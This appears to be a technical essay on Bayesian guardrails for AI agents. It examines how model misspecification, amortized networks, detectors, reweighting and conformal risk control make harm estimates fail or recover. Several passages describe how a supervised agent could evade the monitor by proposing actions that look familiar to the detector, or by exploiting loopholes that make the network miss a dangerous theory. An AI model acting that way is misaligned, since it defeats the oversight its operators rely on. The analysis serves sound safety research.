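Choosing what to average over is also difficult. To run these tests on theories written as programs, the tester would draw true theories from a prior that favors short programs. Almost none of these theories would describe anything like a company's servers. A network could therefore score well on average even if it did badly on the few theories that resemble the real world.

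Real questions with known answers, such as whether a piece of code later failed, avoid this problem and would be a good test of the Predictor on everyday risks. If the Predictor answered ten thousand of them without a failure, that would bound its failure rate at about 0.03%. That is low enough for a warning signal or an ordinary filter, but far above one in a million.

The exploding bandit would be a sensible place to start. A tester could train a network to infer the hidden list, compute the exact posterior over all 1,024 theories in every context, and measure the network's error for each action instead of relying on averages. Simulating millions of episodes would take little compute. The tester could then repeat the experiment with longer hidden lists to see how quickly the error grows, until the exact calculation requires too much compute.

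Even then, the results would apply only to data from the simulator. Talts and colleagues use their test to check only the accuracy of the computation, and Modrák and colleagues note that this kind of test cannot reveal a mismatch between the model and the process that produced the real data. A network could pass every test on simulated servers and still be wrong about a real one whose disk is nearly full.

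## Test the estimator when the model or the data are wrong

Suppose again that restarts lose data whenever a server's disk is nearly full, and that none of the guardrail's theories includes disk space. The exact posterior can then mislead, because it divides its weight among theories that are all false. The network can also fail to return that posterior, because the real logs differ from the simulated logs it was trained on.

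To tell the two failures apart, a tester needs the true chance of harm from an action, the exact posterior's estimate of that chance, and the network's estimate. The difference between the first two measures the first failure, and the difference between the last two measures the second.

### The closest theory can be blind to harm

The harm bounds require the true theory to be among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues note that if it is missing, the posterior for independent observations still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. That divergence is an average over all observations, and everyday observations contribute nearly all of it.

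Take two false theories about the servers, invented for illustration. The timing theory predicts response times very well but gives any restart only a one-in-a-million chance of losing data. The disk theory gives data loss a probability of 1 when the disk is nearly full, which is correct, but its predictions of response times are slightly off. This costs it 0.01 nats per log entry. If response times follow a normal distribution, that is the cost of getting the average wrong by a seventh of a standard deviation. Both theories start with the same prior, and the logs contain no restart on a nearly full disk. The timing theory's expected lead after n entries is

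log lead = n × [ KL(truth ‖ disk theory) − KL(truth ‖ timing theory) ] = 0.01 n

After 1,000 entries the log lead is 10, which is a lead of about 22,000 to one (e¹⁰) over the disk theory. Chance variation in the response times would put the lead between about 250 and 2 million to one in two thirds of cases. At 22,000 to one, the disk theory has so little weight that the averaged estimate of harm from restarting a server with a full disk is 0.0046%, when the true chance is 100%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would have begun to allow the restart after about 300 entries. The cautious rule, with α at 0.005, would block it only until about entry 530, when the disk theory drops out of the plausible set.

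Ville's inequality does not help, because it makes a large fall in posterior weight unlikely only for the theory that generated the data. The weight of a false theory can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

An actual data loss would favor the disk theory by a factor of a million, or 13.8 nats, which offsets about 1,400 ordinary entries that each favor the timing theory by 0.01 nats. If losses are more common than one in 1,400 entries, the disk theory eventually wins. If they occur once in 10,000 entries, the timing theory is closer to the true distribution in KL divergence. After 10,000 entries and one loss, it typically leads by about 10³⁷ to one, and collecting more of the same data makes the estimate worse.

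A class containing every short program also contains the program that combines the timing theory's response times with the disk rule, and this combination would beat both. This is a good argument for a broad class. But a trained network gives weight only to theories that it can represent and has learned to propose, so in practice it may leave out many combinations.

A theory can even fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about the quantity that matters. Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, reproduce a simple case in which a simulator adds a fixed offset to every measurement and the real instrument does not. Some parameter value matches the real data exactly, so the model counts as correct by the textbook definition. But the posterior converges on the true value minus the offset, and more data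 does not remove the error. In the server example, the logs might record only four in five data losses. A theory fitted to those logs as if they were complete would give a loss rate of 8% when the true rate is 10%, and no check against the logs could reveal the mistake.

### The posterior may not reach even the closest theory

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) showed that when every candidate theory is wrong, a Bayesian posterior can fail to converge even to the closest one. Each data point depended on a coin toss. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was noise around zero. On tails, both x and y were exactly zero. The candidate theories were polynomial curves of increasing degree, and none was true because they all assumed the same amount of noise at every x. The best of them was the flat line y = 0, which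 had substantial prior weight.

With 100 data points and curves up to degree 50, the posterior favored wiggly curves that predicted badly. In a similar experiment with many independent inputs, the posterior shifted toward more complex models as the data grew. When the researchers removed the exact zeros, so that the assumption of equal noise held, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well.

This happens because an average over many false theories can predict better than any one of them. A single curve with constant noise must use the same noise level for the exact points and the noisy ones. A mixture of wiggly curves can agree closely at zero and spread out elsewhere, which roughly imitates the real pattern. The mixture therefore gets a better log-probability score than the flat line, even though its individual curves are far from the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen say that standard Bayes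 is fine for anyone who cares only about that score. This is somewhat reassuring about the 2026 Predictor, which outputs averaged probabilities, but the false individual curves are a problem for a guardrail that consults theories one at a time, as the plausible set does.

The proposed repair is to raise the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, called the learning rate, so that each observation counts for less. In the polynomial example, an algorithm set the rate to about 0.4 based on the data, and the resulting predictions were good. The table shows the results of applying the same rate to the two server theories.

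| Log entries | Estimated harm on a full disk, ordinary Bayes | Estimated harm, learning rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 300 | 4.7% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.0046% | 1.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0001% (the timing theory's own estimate) | 0.0046% |

A lower learning rate delays the error, but the posterior still ends up favoring the timing theory. It would help a guardrail most when data are scarce. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that further study is needed to determine whether the inconsistency occurs in real data, so their result is best read as proof that a sensible prior and plenty of data are not enough to guarantee a reliable posterior.

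Until recently, using a different learning rate meant running a slow sampler again. Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026), in *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, trained a single network that takes the rate as an input. On four standard benchmarks, its posteriors were competitive with those from conventional samplers over a wide range of rates. A guardrail built this way could estimate harm at several rates and use the highest estimate. In the server example at 1,000 entries, a rate of 0.1 gives a harm estimate of 27%, which would block the restart. Using the highest estimate would cause more refusals, since a very low rate returns the prior.

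### When the network leaves its own model's posterior

The second failure is specific to amortized inference. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for training amortized networks, contrasts it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. If such a sampler converges, it returns the posterior for the assumed model, even when that model describes reality poorly. But when an amortized network is given data unlike its training simulations, its output may reflect the training set and the network's design, and may not correspond to any Bayesian update.

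Suppose theories A, B and C all treat restart times as the same random noise, and the simulated logs used to train the network contain restarts of up to a minute. If a real restart takes ten minutes, it has the same tiny probability under all three theories, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and the probability of theory C (restarts lose data during a backup) stays at 13%. But the network was never trained on a restart that long, so its estimate for C could be far from 13%.

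*Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022), an early broad study of the problem, found that misspecification can badly damage the results of the neural methods. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024), Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues measured this damage using a standard model of how people make quick two-way decisions. They replaced 10% of the simulated reaction times with fast guesses, slow responses from wandering attention, or both, and compared their network with a converged conventional sampler that used the same, now incorrect, model. Both columns of the table give a distance between distributions that is zero when they are identical.

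| Test data | Network's distance from the sampler's posterior | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The middle column shows the second failure on its own, because the sampler and the network used the same wrong model. A tenth of the data was enough to move the network's estimate about ten times further from the posterior it was meant to approximate.

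### What a detector can flag

The last column comes from a detector that Schmitt and colleagues built into the network. One part of the network compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers, and training pushes these lists toward a standard normal distribution. At run time, the detector compares the lists from real data with those from simulations and raises an alarm if the distance is larger than chance would explain. Training it doesn't require examples of the real failure. In this experiment, larger errors came with higher detector scores.

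The detector is less reliable on single cases, and a guardrail would have to judge single cases. In tests on models of the early COVID-19 epidemic, with a 5% false alarm rate, it almost always detected a wrong model from five time series. From one series, it detected the three wrong models 99.8%, 79% and 63% of the time. Schmitt and colleagues then ran the detector on Germany's real case numbers from March and April 2020, got no alarm, and concluded that their model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because the detector also misses the hardest to detect of the three wrong models 37% of the time when it has only one series.

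The detector's ability to catch a wrong model also depends on which information the compression keeps. In a test with 100 observations per dataset and two unknown averages, a network that kept only two numbers failed to detect that the observations were more spread out than the model assumed. Its estimates were not much worse, because it needed only the averages. But even an exact posterior is misleading when the assumed spread is wrong. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, a 95% interval contains the true average only about two thirds of the time, so a network could compute its model's posterior correctly and still give an overconfident answer without triggering the detector. A network that kept four numbers detected the wrong spread, but its estimates were less accurate.

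*Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows* (Akhmetzhanova, Cuesta-Lazaro and Mishra-Sharma, 2025) tested whether alarms track errors on a harder problem. It used three families of simulated universes, Astrid, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, which treat small-scale processes such as supernovae differently. The researchers trained their networks on 13,500 maps of matter or gas from Astrid, then used the other two families as stand-ins for the real universe. The detector ranked each new map by how probable its compressed form was among Astrid maps, so maps similar to Astrid's should have an average rank of about 50%. The researchers measured error as the area between the coverage curve and the diagonal, which ranges from 0 for perfect calibration to 0.5.

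For maps of total matter, SIMBA's average rank fell from over 50% to about 20% as the maps included finer detail, while IllustrisTNG's fell only to about 45%. For gas maps, both fell below 20%. Over the same range, the calibration error rose from under 0.05 to about 0.1 for matter and to between 0.15 and 0.25 for gas, so estimates were generally worse when the data were less familiar.

Gas was an important exception, because IllustrisTNG looked more familiar than SIMBA but had considerably larger errors. Schmitt and colleagues' results on images of handwritten digits show a similar reversal. Their network had trained on the digits 0 to 4. Of the five new digits, 9 set off the strongest alarm but had the smallest error. A guardrail therefore can't convert the strength of an alarm into a safety margin. Even an average rank of 20% is weak evidence about individual maps, because at least 16%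 of them must then rank above the lowest 5% and would pass a detector with that cutoff.

Akhmetzhanova and colleagues argue that no detector of this kind can catch an unmodeled process that leaves the same traces in the data as a change in one of the model's own parameters. The data then look ordinary, but the estimate is biased. They recommend combining several kinds of measurement that respond differently to the two causes. For the servers, this would mean reading disk usage directly as well as the restart logs.

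Disagreement between networks is another possible warning sign. *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) trains several posterior networks and treats large differences between them on the observed data as a possible result of too few simulations, poor training or a wrong model. This can work when the observed data are unlike the training simulations, since separately trained networks often extrapolate in different directions. It can't detect a wrong model when all the networks have accurately learned the posterior that model implies.

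### Correcting the estimate with real outcomes

Some methods change the training to make the network more robust. *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2023) penalizes the network for using features on which simulated and real data differ. This limits extreme extrapolation, but in a guardrail the feature that differs might be the one that reveals the danger. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) concentrates training on simulations close to the observed data, which improved accuracy and calibration on two synthetic problems and one real one. Because this training depends on the observed data, a guardrail would have to repeat part of it for each new case.

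Neither method supplies information that the simulator lacks, which has to come from real cases with known answers. Ruhlmann and colleagues first train a network on 50,000 simulations, then correct it with 10 to 1,000 such cases. The correction uses flow matching, which trains a network to move samples gradually from one distribution to another. One flow moves each real observation toward data that the simulator could have produced. A second flow moves the resulting posterior samples toward the known answers.

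Ruhlmann and colleagues ran two of their four tests on laboratory equipment. In one, they inferred how far a hatch in a small wind tunnel was open, between 0 and 45 degrees, from 50 pressure readings. In the other, they inferred the color of a lamp and the effect of two polarizing filters in a light tunnel from a photograph. Their method did substantially better than the alternatives when there were few real cases, and all the methods improved with more. Training took five or six minutes. They expect to need more real cases when misspecification is severe and there are many unknowns, but they don't yet have a formula for how many.

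Ruhlmann and colleagues include the second flow because correcting only the observations, as the earlier method RoPE does, can fail in a way that matters to guardrails. RoPE assumes that, given the matching simulated data, the real data contain no further information about the unknowns. They point out that this assumption fails when the simulator ignores one of the unknowns altogether, as the server theories ignore disk space. In their experiment on this point, correcting only the observations gave worse results as the dependence grew.

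A guardrail could use this approach for everyday harms. For example, a company can restart a thousand test servers, some with full disks, and record which ones lose data. Rare harms are harder to test this way, as the table shows for cases drawn at random from ordinary use.

| Share of actions that cause harm | Chance that 10 real cases include none | Chance that 1,000 real cases include none |
|---|---|---|
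| 10% | 35% | under 0.001% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 99.999% | 99.9% |

A correction trained on a thousand harmless outcomes has no examples of harm to learn from. It may make the estimates worse, because every high estimate of harm in its training data was a false alarm, and it can learn to lower them all. For a catastrophe, no one can deliberately collect the missing cases.

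*MA-SBI* (2026) tries to replace the labeled cases with side information, such as text. On one synthetic benchmark, its results were statistically equivalent to those of a reference network. This could be useful where an engineer can describe a problem in words, but somebody still has to know about the problem.

### Two faults to try in the exploding bandit

The exploding bandit, in which a reward above a limit ends the episode, lets a tester separate these cases with little effort. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 under the guardrail's theories, and the tester secretly changes the game in one of two ways. Suppose also that an arm's average reward is 2 below the limit the guardrail uses, and that the posterior's estimate of that average is correct.

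| Change to the game | Guardrail's estimate per pull | True chance of explosion per pull | Visible in the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% | – |
| Standard deviation is 2 instead of 1 | 2.3% | 16% | Yes |
| Limit is 1 lower than the guardrail assumes | 2.3% | 16% | No |

With a 5% threshold, the guardrail allows the arm in all three games. Over 25 pulls, the chance of an explosion rises from 44% in the unaltered game to 99% in the two altered ones. This is the first failure, because the estimate is wrong even though the posterior is exact. The second row would also test a trained network for the second failure, because the network would receive rewards well outside its training range. The tester could compare its answers with the exact calculation.

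A detector would do well on the second row. If the arms' averages are known, a test on ten rewards with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the doubled standard deviation about 92% of the time. It could not detect the error in the third row, because the rewards there follow exactly the distribution that the theories predict. Only the theory of when a reward causes harm is wrong.

### Partial theories, the meaning of harm, and abstention

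Bengio and colleagues have three replies to this kind of problem, each at an early stage. The first is to derive bounds from partial theories, which explain only some of the data. This would address the server example, because a partial theory stating only that restarts on full disks lose data makes no predictions about response times, so it would not be penalized 0.01 nats per entry for getting them slightly wrong. The difficulty is weighing theories that cover different observations against each other. The 2026 design moves toward partial theories, since the Predictor assigns probabilities to single statements. Even so, something in the data or the prior has to make the statement about disks plausible.

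Their second reply is to keep a probability distribution over what "harm" means, so that the guardrail does not rely on a single wrong interpretation. Suppose the distribution gives 70% to "permanent loss of data" and 30% to "any interruption for customers". A restart is certain to interrupt customers, so its estimated harm is at least 30%, even if the theories predict no risk to the data. This protects against misreading the instruction, but it blocks every routine restart until someone settles what "harm" means. It also doesn't protect against consequences that the theories fail to predict. Even with 100% of the weight on "permanent loss of data", the timing theory would still put the risk at one in a million.

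The third is abstention, since their guardrail declines any action whose estimated harm is too high. But neither failure necessarily raises that estimate, and in the server example the first one lowers it. A designer would have to add a second rule, to refuse or ask a person whenever a detector finds the situation unfamiliar. With a 5% false-alarm rate, this rule would interrupt about 50 of every 1,000 routine actions. That may be tolerable for an agent that runs servers, but probably not for one that does research, whose work is meant to take it into unfamiliar situations. The supervised agent could also learn to propose actions that look familiar to the detector. Schmitt and colleagues note that adversarial inputs to an amortized network can count as a subtle form of misspecification.

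Even with that drawback, the rule covers only part of the problem. In the bandit, a guardrail that stopped at every alarm would usually stop within a few pulls when the rewards are too spread out, but with the lowered limit it would keep approving the arm until the first explosion.

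## Refine or verify the estimates before relying on them

A detector can stop a guardrail from using a doubtful estimate, but it does not improve the estimate. The methods in the table improve it or attach a guarantee to it, and are listed roughly in order of how much computation they need.

| Method | Main cost | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the network's samples | Scoring each sampled theory against the data | Wrong weights on theories the network proposes | Theories it never proposes |
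| Running a conventional sampler | Seconds to months of computing per case | Most of the remaining approximation gap | A wrong model |
| Training for caution | More simulations, sometimes many times more | Overconfidence on average | Overconfidence in single cases |
| Adjusting on labeled cases | Cases with known answers | Misleading confidence levels | Situations unlike the labeled cases |
| Formal proof | A mathematical model of everything the action could affect | Doubt about how the system behaves in that model | Errors in the model |

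### Reweighting the network's samples

Importance sampling treats the network's posterior as a draft. The designer draws n theories from q and gives each one a weight:

w(τ) = P(τ) P(D | τ) / q(τ | D)

Weighted averages then replace plain ones. A theory that the network proposes too rarely gets a large weight, which makes up for the missing draws. If q is exact, every weight equals the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule. The effective sample size measures how far the weights are from equal:

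n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Dividing it by n gives the sample efficiency, which is 100% when all the weights are the same.

Suppose that in the server example the network assigns 80% to theory A (restarts are safe), 18% to theory B (every restart carries a 20% risk), and only 2% to theory C (restarts lose data during a backup). It then estimates the risk at 5.6%, while the exact posterior gives 15%. The table shows a typical set of 1,000 draws.

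| Theory | Draws | Prior × likelihood | Weight per draw | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.600 | 0.75 | 75% |
| B | 180 | 0.098 | 0.55 | 12% |
| C | 20 | 0.100 | 5.00 | 13% |

The weighted shares match the exact posterior, so the estimate returns to 15%. In an actual run, the number of draws of C would vary by four or five, which would move the estimate by about two percentage points. The effective sample size is 635, an efficiency of 63%.

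Now suppose the network gives C only 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 draws is C. The remaining weights are then about 0.73 for A and 0.54 for B, the efficiency is about 99%, and the estimate of harm stays at about 3%. If C is drawn once, its weight is 100, the efficiency drops to 6%, and the estimate jumps to 15%. Low efficiency is therefore a good warning sign, but high efficiency can mean either that the network is accurate or that the draws include nothing that it underestimated.

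### Gravitational waves

Astronomy provides the best evidence that a designer can use a network for speed and then correct its answer. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) studied signals from merging black holes. Their network, DINGO, takes a recording and proposes values for 15 unknowns, such as the masses and the position in the sky, usually in under a minute. Astronomers understand the detectors' noise well enough to compute a likelihood, so the researchers could correct the network's answer by weighting each of its 100,000 proposals per event.

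Computing that likelihood requires simulating the wave each proposed merger would have produced. With the slower of the two wave models in the study, a conventional sampler would need several months per event. Reweighting took about 10 hours on one graphics processor and 64 processor cores, because the simulations can run in parallel.

For the event GW151012, the network's posterior differed from a conventional sampler's by 0.053 nats of Jensen–Shannon divergence on the worst parameter. After reweighting, the largest difference was 0.0022 nats, just above the 0.002 within which astronomers treat posteriors as indistinguishable. The reweighted samples also gave an estimate of the sum in Bayes' rule about ten times more precise than a standard method's. Across 42 events, the median efficiency was 10.9% with one wave model and 4.4% with the other, so 100,000 proposals were equivalent to roughly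 11,000 and 4,400 exact draws.

The network often failed to learn one unknown, the phase of the wave, and returned the prior for it. Dax and colleagues instead inferred the phase from the likelihood, which they evaluated on a grid of 5,001 values for each proposal. A guardrail designer could similarly use a network to search the large space of theories and an exact calculation for any part small enough to list.

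Efficiency was also very low for bad inputs. It was below 0.5% with both wave models for an event that contained an instrument glitch and may not fit either model. It was about 0.001% for a recording that contained a glitch and no signal, and about 0.01% for data that researchers had deliberately corrupted to mislead the network. The last result is encouraging for a guardrail whose supervised agent may search for loopholes. However, efficiency would stay high if a loophole made the network overlook one theory but get the others right, because the check detects misplaced samples but not missing ones.

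Dax and colleagues expect their network to cover the whole posterior, because its training minimizes the forward KL divergence, which is infinite if the network gives no probability to something the posterior includes. But the network can still give a region so little probability that the draws miss it. They report that their estimate of the sum was occasionally too low because the network put too little probability in the tails. To check one event, they repeated the reweighting with proposals built from a conventional sampler's output, and the two estimates of the sum's logarithm agreed to within 0.01. They caution that the two calculations were not fully independent.

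### Escalating only the difficult cases

Reweighting every estimate can be slow, and sometimes the network's samples are too poor to reweight. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, describe a procedure that spends computing time only on the cases that seem to need it. Before using the network at all, they test its calibration on simulated data and check that it can recover known parameter values. Each real dataset then goes through up to three steps:

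1. The network produces 2,000 samples. A test compares a short summary of the dataset with the summaries of the training simulations, and accepts the samples unless the dataset is further from the average than 95% of the simulations.
2. If the test rejects the dataset, the procedure reweights the samples. It then estimates how heavy the tail of the largest weights is, using a statistic called Pareto k̂. Above 0.7, the number of samples needed for a reliable answer quickly becomes impractical.
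3. If k̂ is above 0.7, the procedure runs 2,048 short Markov chains in parallel, starting from the network's samples, and accepts the result if the chains agree with one another.

| Problem | Datasets | Accepted from the network | After reweighting | After Markov chains | Unresolved | Total time | Time with Markov chains for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 min | 85 min |
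| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 min | 688 min |
| Mouse behavior | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 min | 2,217 min |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 min | 11,594 min |

The procedure took half a day instead of ten days. The network did worst on extreme values, which the researchers had deliberately included by drawing the test cases from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training. A guardrail like this would answer most routine actions immediately and make the agent wait for the others. On the human decisions, the Markov chains used an average of 57 seconds of computing per dataset they settled, which is an acceptable delay before restarting a server. The guardrail should block any cases the chains don't settle or refer them to a person.

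The first step is the weak one because it tests whether the data look familiar, not whether the answer is right. Li and colleagues found that some familiar datasets still got poor posteriors, and they recommend reweighting every case when accuracy is essential. A guardrail should do this for any type of action that could cause serious harm, even when the network's first estimate of the risk is low, because the estimate may be low only because the network missed a dangerous theory.

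The last step is not a complete safeguard either. Dax and colleagues note that a Markov chain can miss separate regions of a posterior in a finite run. Starting the chains from the network's samples saves time, but it places them in regions the network has already found. Li and colleagues add that training gets harder with more than about ten unknowns, and a guardrail's theories would have far more.

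### Theories without a computable score

Reweighting and Markov chains both require the prior and the likelihood of any theory the sampler proposes. If theories are programs, as in Bengio's earlier proposals, the designer gets the prior from the program's length and the likelihood by running the program on the data. Scoring 1,000 sampled theories on a million log entries takes a billion predictions. The scores don't depend on the proposed action, so the guardrail can reuse them until new data arrive. The correction only brings the estimate closer to the exact posterior, which can itself be wrong if no theory accounts for disk space.

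When nobody can compute the likelihood, a designer can train a second network to estimate it. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that prior times likelihood divided by posterior must be the same for every parameter value, so any variation measures the error of the two networks. In the server example, this ratio is the weight, which varied from 0.55 to 5.00. The check is less reliable with a learned likelihood than with a real one, because two networks trained on the same simulations can have matching errors.

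In the 2026 Scientist AI design, the Explainer refines estimates by proposing intermediate statements, and the Predictor supplies their probabilities. For example, the exact posterior gives the statement "a restart during a backup loses data" a probability of 12.5%. The chance of data loss is 100% if the statement is true and 2.8% if it is false, so the average is 0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × 0.028, or 15%. If the Predictor gives the statement only 1%, the average is about 4%, and drawing more sets of statements makes that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 15%. Bengio and colleagues write that the Explainer is "not an independent source of truth".

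The Explainer can still help because the Predictor may judge several simple statements better than one difficult one, just as a proof sketch makes it easier to judge whether a theorem is true. If the Predictor's direct answer is 15% and the average over statements is 4%, at least one of them is wrong, and the guardrail could block the action until someone finds out why. But training works by removing such inconsistencies, so a well-trained Predictor's estimates would usually be consistent even when they were wrong.

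A better check would use information from outside the two networks. Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to consider whether a reported claim is true. If an engineer's message says that the backup has finished, one of the statements must be that it has. The code around the Predictor can call other tools, so it could look up the backup's status instead of relying on the Predictor's probability. This works for statements that a tool can check quickly, which are probably a small share of those that matter for a complicated action.

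### Training for caution, and when it backfires

A designer can also try to make the network less confident from the start. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues, 2022) does this with a technique called balancing. The network is a classifier that estimates the probability that a given parameter value produced a given dataset. Training penalizes the network when its average estimate on true pairs plus its average estimate on mismatched pairs differs from 1. The exact probabilities satisfy this condition, so the network can still converge to them with enough simulations. With few simulations, the penalty discourages the extreme probabilities that make a posterior too narrow.

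The balanced networks were conservative on every benchmark and training size in that study. *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors* (Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues, 2023) extended the technique to networks that output the posterior directly, and these also tended to be conservative. Averaging several networks, as Hermans and colleagues did, also helps.

In his thesis, Delaunoy goes further and averages over 100 networks drawn from a distribution he chose to make the average nearly calibrated before any training. These averages were conservative, or only slightly overconfident, after as few as about ten simulations. That is useful in fields with slow simulations, such as cosmology, where 44,100 simulations took more than 35 million processor hours. However, each answer requires 100 network evaluations, and matching the accuracy of an ordinary network can take orders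 of magnitude more simulations. Delaunoy also says that none of this guarantees a conservative posterior.

He also points out that whether a posterior counts as conservative depends on how one writes down the unknowns. In his example, the smallest 95% region for a parameter runs from −1.95 to 1.95. Converting that region to the exponential of the parameter gives 0.14 to 7.02, but the smallest 95% region for the exponential is 0.03 to 5.23. Lists of theories have a similar problem. If theory C appears on the list as ten equivalent programs, each has a weight of 1.25%. With α at 0.1, the plausible set includes C when it is listed as a single theory but excludes all ten versions, and the worst-case estimate falls from 100% to 20%.

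A flatter posterior can make a guardrail that averages over theories less safe. Suppose the network puts 90% of the weight on a theory that gives an action a 20% chance of causing harm, and 10% on a theory under which the action is harmless. The average probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. If cautious training moves the weights to 50% each, the average falls to 10%. A guardrail with a 15% threshold would block the action in the first case and allow it in the second. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition of epistemic caution, an output of 10% when the posterior is 18% is not a failure at any level ρ.

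Lowering the learning rate, which the network of Sun and colleagues allows, has the same effect here. If the two theories started with equal priors, a rate of 0.5 reduces the odds from 9:1 to 3:1, and the estimate falls to 15%. In the earlier example of the nearly full disk, a lower rate raised the estimate because the data had favored the harmless theory.

A guardrail that uses the highest harm estimate in the plausible set avoids this problem. Its estimate is 20% with either set of weights, as long as the harmful theory stays in the set. Raising all the posterior weights to a power below 1 brings them closer together, which can add theories to the set but never remove any. Cautious training therefore suits a worst-case rule. An averaging design like the 2026 Predictor needs estimates that err toward overestimating harm, which is a different goal from being less certain about everything.

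### Adjusting confidence with labeled cases

Some methods leave the network unchanged and use cases with known answers to correct the confidence it reports. *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models* (Carzon, Masserano and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Frequentist-Bayes, or FreB. For each candidate value of the unknown, FreB learns from labeled cases what posterior densities the network typically gives that value when it is the true one. For a new dataset, the 90% confidence set leaves out a value only if its density falls in the lowest 10% of those densities. If the set works as intended, it contains the true value 90% of the time whatever that value is, not just on average over the prior.

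One test of the adjustment used simulated gamma rays. A network trained on rays like those from the Crab Nebula estimated the energy and direction of rays from other sources. Its 90% regions contained the true values 86% of the time for the Crab itself, 81% for a bright galaxy called Markarian 421, and 73% for a hypothetical dark matter signal with more high-energy rays. After the adjustment, coverage was 90% for all three. Another test used real measurements of stars. The regions from a network trained mostly on giant stars had almost no chance of containing the true values for stars like the Sun. The adjustment restored 90% coverage there too, with larger regions.

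The labeled cases can have a different mix of true values from the new cases, but the process that turns a true value into data must be the same. The adjustment is itself learned, so the number of labeled cases limits how good its coverage can be. Delaunoy says most methods that aim for reliable coverage in individual cases add another layer of approximation in this way.

FreB could correct a guardrail that consistently underestimates the probability of a known theory. If the network always gives theory C a weight of 0.0001%, that weight is normal for data produced by C, so C stays in the confidence set. Someone still has to list C as a candidate and simulate servers that behave as C predicts.

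The method would keep too many theories. One would be the copy of the true theory that adds a disaster if the agent takes an action nobody has tried. It produces the same data as the true theory, so no data could justify leaving it out, and a set that contains the true theory 90% of the time, whichever theory is true, must nearly always include it. If a guardrail blocked any action that leads to disaster under some theory in the set, it would refuse everything new. The prior in a Bayesian guardrail exists largely to rule out such theories, but a guarantee that holds for every theory can't use the prior that way. The guarantee also applies to each dataset separately, whereas Proposition 4.5 holds for the whole life of the system.

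### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control promises less, but a designer can apply it to the guardrail's decisions without listing theories. The designer collects n cases and picks the least strict setting whose errors are rare enough. If each case counts as either an error or not, the rule is

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

To limit missed harmful actions to 1%, the designer would collect actions known to be harmful, run the guardrail on them, and lower the blocking threshold until the inequality holds. With 99 harmful actions, the guardrail must catch all of them. With 999, it can miss at most nine. A limit of one in a million would require at least 999,999 harmful actions.

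The result holds if the new action is exchangeable with the collected ones, meaning that any order of arrival would have been equally likely. It limits only the expected miss rate, averaged over the collections the designer might have gathered. With 99 harmful actions, there is about a 37% chance that the guardrail's actual miss rate is above 1%. The rule needs only 99 cases because it limits the average, whereas 95% confidence that the actual miss rate is at most 1% requires about 300. Using all actions instead of only harmful ones would be a mistake, because if 0.5% of actions are harmful, even a guardrail that allows everything keeps harmful approvals below 1% of all actions.

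In *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration*, Byun, Yoon and Chang (2026) applied conformal risk control to a learned posterior. They trained a network to infer the settings of an epidemic simulator and used it to reconstruct the 2010 measles outbreak in Malawi. Keeping the most probable 90% of the network's samples gave bands that contained every week evaluated but, at about 6,100 cases wide on average, were too wide to be of much use. They then chose which samples to keep by testing the resulting bands on hundreds of synthetic outbreaks. The new bands were narrower than the original ones and those from Markov chain Monte Carlo, and they missed close to the intended 10% of weeks.

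The misses coincided with the decline of the outbreak, which followed a shape that the simulator could not reproduce. A guardrail could similarly meet its limit on average but have most of its misses in one kind of situation that its theories describe badly. Byun and colleagues also built their test cases from the network's own posterior plus invented errors, so the guarantee applies to a real outbreak only if the real errors resemble the invented ones.

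An agent that learns from rejections would break exchangeability, since its later actions would differ from the ones the designer collected. Exchangeability can break without hostile intent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of self-driving cars. A million safe miles might suggest a low accident rate, but human drivers could start to drive more aggressively around the cars once they are used to them.

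### Proving that a system is safe

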